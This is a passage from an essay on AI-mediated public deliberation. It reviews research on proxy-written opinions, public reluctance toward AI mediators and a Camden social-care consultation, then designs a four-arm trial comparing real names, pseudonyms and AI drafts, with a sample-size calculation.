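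The opinions may reflect the model more than the user. The paper measures how similar the opinions in a discussion are, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that representatives wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

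*Habermolt* leaves open whether deliberation by proxy can change the people being represented. They might learn something from reading the result, but it would be hard to separate that from the effect of a newspaper article or of time passing. A proxy might be more useful as a messenger. After the discussion, it could tell a resident that somebody had asked where people without a computer would apply for benefits, and she could think about that in private.

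### Who would agree to take part

A platform's design can't help people who decline to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 people in Germany about taking part in discussions where AI or humans did tasks such as summarising contributions, checking facts or adding up opinions. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans.

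People were less interested in taking part when AI did the job, by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. They also rated the discussion's quality, a combined measure of fairness, trust and room for diverse views, 0.29 points lower, or about 0.22 standard deviations. These effects were small on average but varied between people. Those who saw large benefits in AI, few risks, or something humanlike in it showed little or no reluctance, while sceptics showed more.

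Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide because it follows attitudes to AI rather than the familiar gaps in education or income. People preferred a human for many jobs, and they were especially wary of AI that processes arguments, for example by summarising or aggregating them, as the library's mediator does. They didn't mind AI checking facts.

The respondents were judging descriptions, whereas people who have used an AI mediator tend to like it, as in the Habermas Machine experiments. But those participants had already agreed to take part. If the council's letter mentions AI and the sceptics throw it away, the twelve participants will be unrepresentative from the start, and their satisfaction will make the platform look more popular than it is. Consultation Guru notes that a better analysis of an unrepresentative group "is still an analysis of an unrepresentative group."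 Offering sceptics a version with a human mediator would help, at some expense.

A more basic problem with an online process is that the neighbour has no computer at home. He applies for benefits at the library, and he would have to join the discussion about the library there too, where other people could see his screen. The organiser would need to lend him a tablet.

Public bodies already use AI in consultations, but mostly for tasks that don't give people a safer way to change their minds. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), which reports on a study with the OECD, covers 50 cases from 22 countries. The most common uses are finding patterns in large numbers of comments, answering questions through chatbots, and translation.

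A trial in London comes closer. In September 2025, Camden Council (2025) launched a public conversation on adult social care using Waves, a process that the think tank Demos runs with the council and others. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Like the library group's private opening, the question asked people for their priorities rather than which side they were on. Then 41 of the residents, chosen at random to reflect the borough, discussed the subject over three online sessions before the ideas went back to the public. Carl Miller, a co-director of Waves, writes in *Digital Democracy* that the process's ranking picks out statements that create common ground between opposed groups.

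Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a discussion held partly by audio only, because the organisers wondered whether people would speak more freely if no one could see them. Being unseen did not seem to be what encouraged people to speak. Several participants would have preferred to see each other, and starting with video helped them get on once the cameras were off. In groups without a facilitator, software nudged people who had not spoken, but there were still many silences, and some people found even 10 to 15 minutes too long. Nevertheless, between 83 and 93 percent felt they had a chance to contribute.

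These are the impressions of somebody who works on the project. Few people may have taken a side on social care, too, so they may have had less face to protect than the library's neighbours do. Still, the trial is a reason not to hide everything. The twelve could introduce themselves on a short video call, without mentioning the library, and then move to the chat under pseudonyms, though the call would make it a little easier to guess who was who.

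### A trial of the design

Most of the experiments behind these steps used strangers, who have little face to lose with one another. A proper test would recruit people from the same neighbourhoods to discuss a real local decision in groups of twelve. It would randomly assign each group to one of four versions:

| | No draft | AI draft that members can contest |
|---|---|---|
| **Real names** | Version A | Version B |
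| **Pseudonyms** | Version C | Version D |

Everyone would read the same briefing and privately rate their position on the question from 0 to 10 before the discussion, straight after it and a month later. A fifth group would only fill in the three questionnaires, to show how much answers change on their own. That group's typical change from the first rating to the last would be the baseline, and any lasting change beyond it would count as an effect of taking part. Participants in the groups with pseudonyms would also guess who had written what, so that the researchers could tell whether the pseudonyms had hidden people's identities.

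The trial would need to be large. Suppose the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between named and pseudonymous groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, and that members of a group end up slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05). The number of people is:

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 11 × 0.05) / 0.2² ≈ 1,215

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance, and 11 is the number of other people in each group. That makes 104 groups, divided equally between the four versions, plus extra people to allow for those who don't answer a month later. Testing whether the draft works differently with and without names takes four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

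The results could point in several directions:

- **Pseudonymous groups change more, and the change is still there a month later.** Face was holding people back, and hiding names is worth the trouble.
- **Pseudonymous groups change more at first, then return to their old ratings.** Pseudonyms made it easier to go along with the room for an evening.
- **Names make no difference.** Either the private rating already protects people enough, or the question was not embarrassing. If the same thing happened on a subject that had divided the town for years, organisers could use real names and have fewer problems with accountability and bad faith.
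- **Named groups change more.** People may need to know who is speaking before they trust an argument, and hiding names would be getting in the way.
- **Most people endorse the AI's draft, but their ratings move no more than in groups without one.** The draft has produced a compromise or outward agreement, and the council should describe it as that.
- **The draft leads to larger changes that last.** It has probably helped people to revise their beliefs, especially if they can explain why. If nearly every group with a draft moved the same way, the researchers should repeat the trial with a different model before believing it.
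- **The draft helps only the named groups.** It is doing the same job as a pseudonym by giving people a text to move towards, and an organiser could choose whichever of the two costs less.

The trial could not show whether an effect came from the draft being written by AI or from having a draft at all. Testing that would require more groups, with drafts written by a person. The researchers should also record how many people drop out when they learn that AI is involved. They should tell everyone about the AI before assigning the versions. Otherwise, people sceptical of AI would drop out only from the groups with a draft, and those groups would look more open to persuasion than they are.
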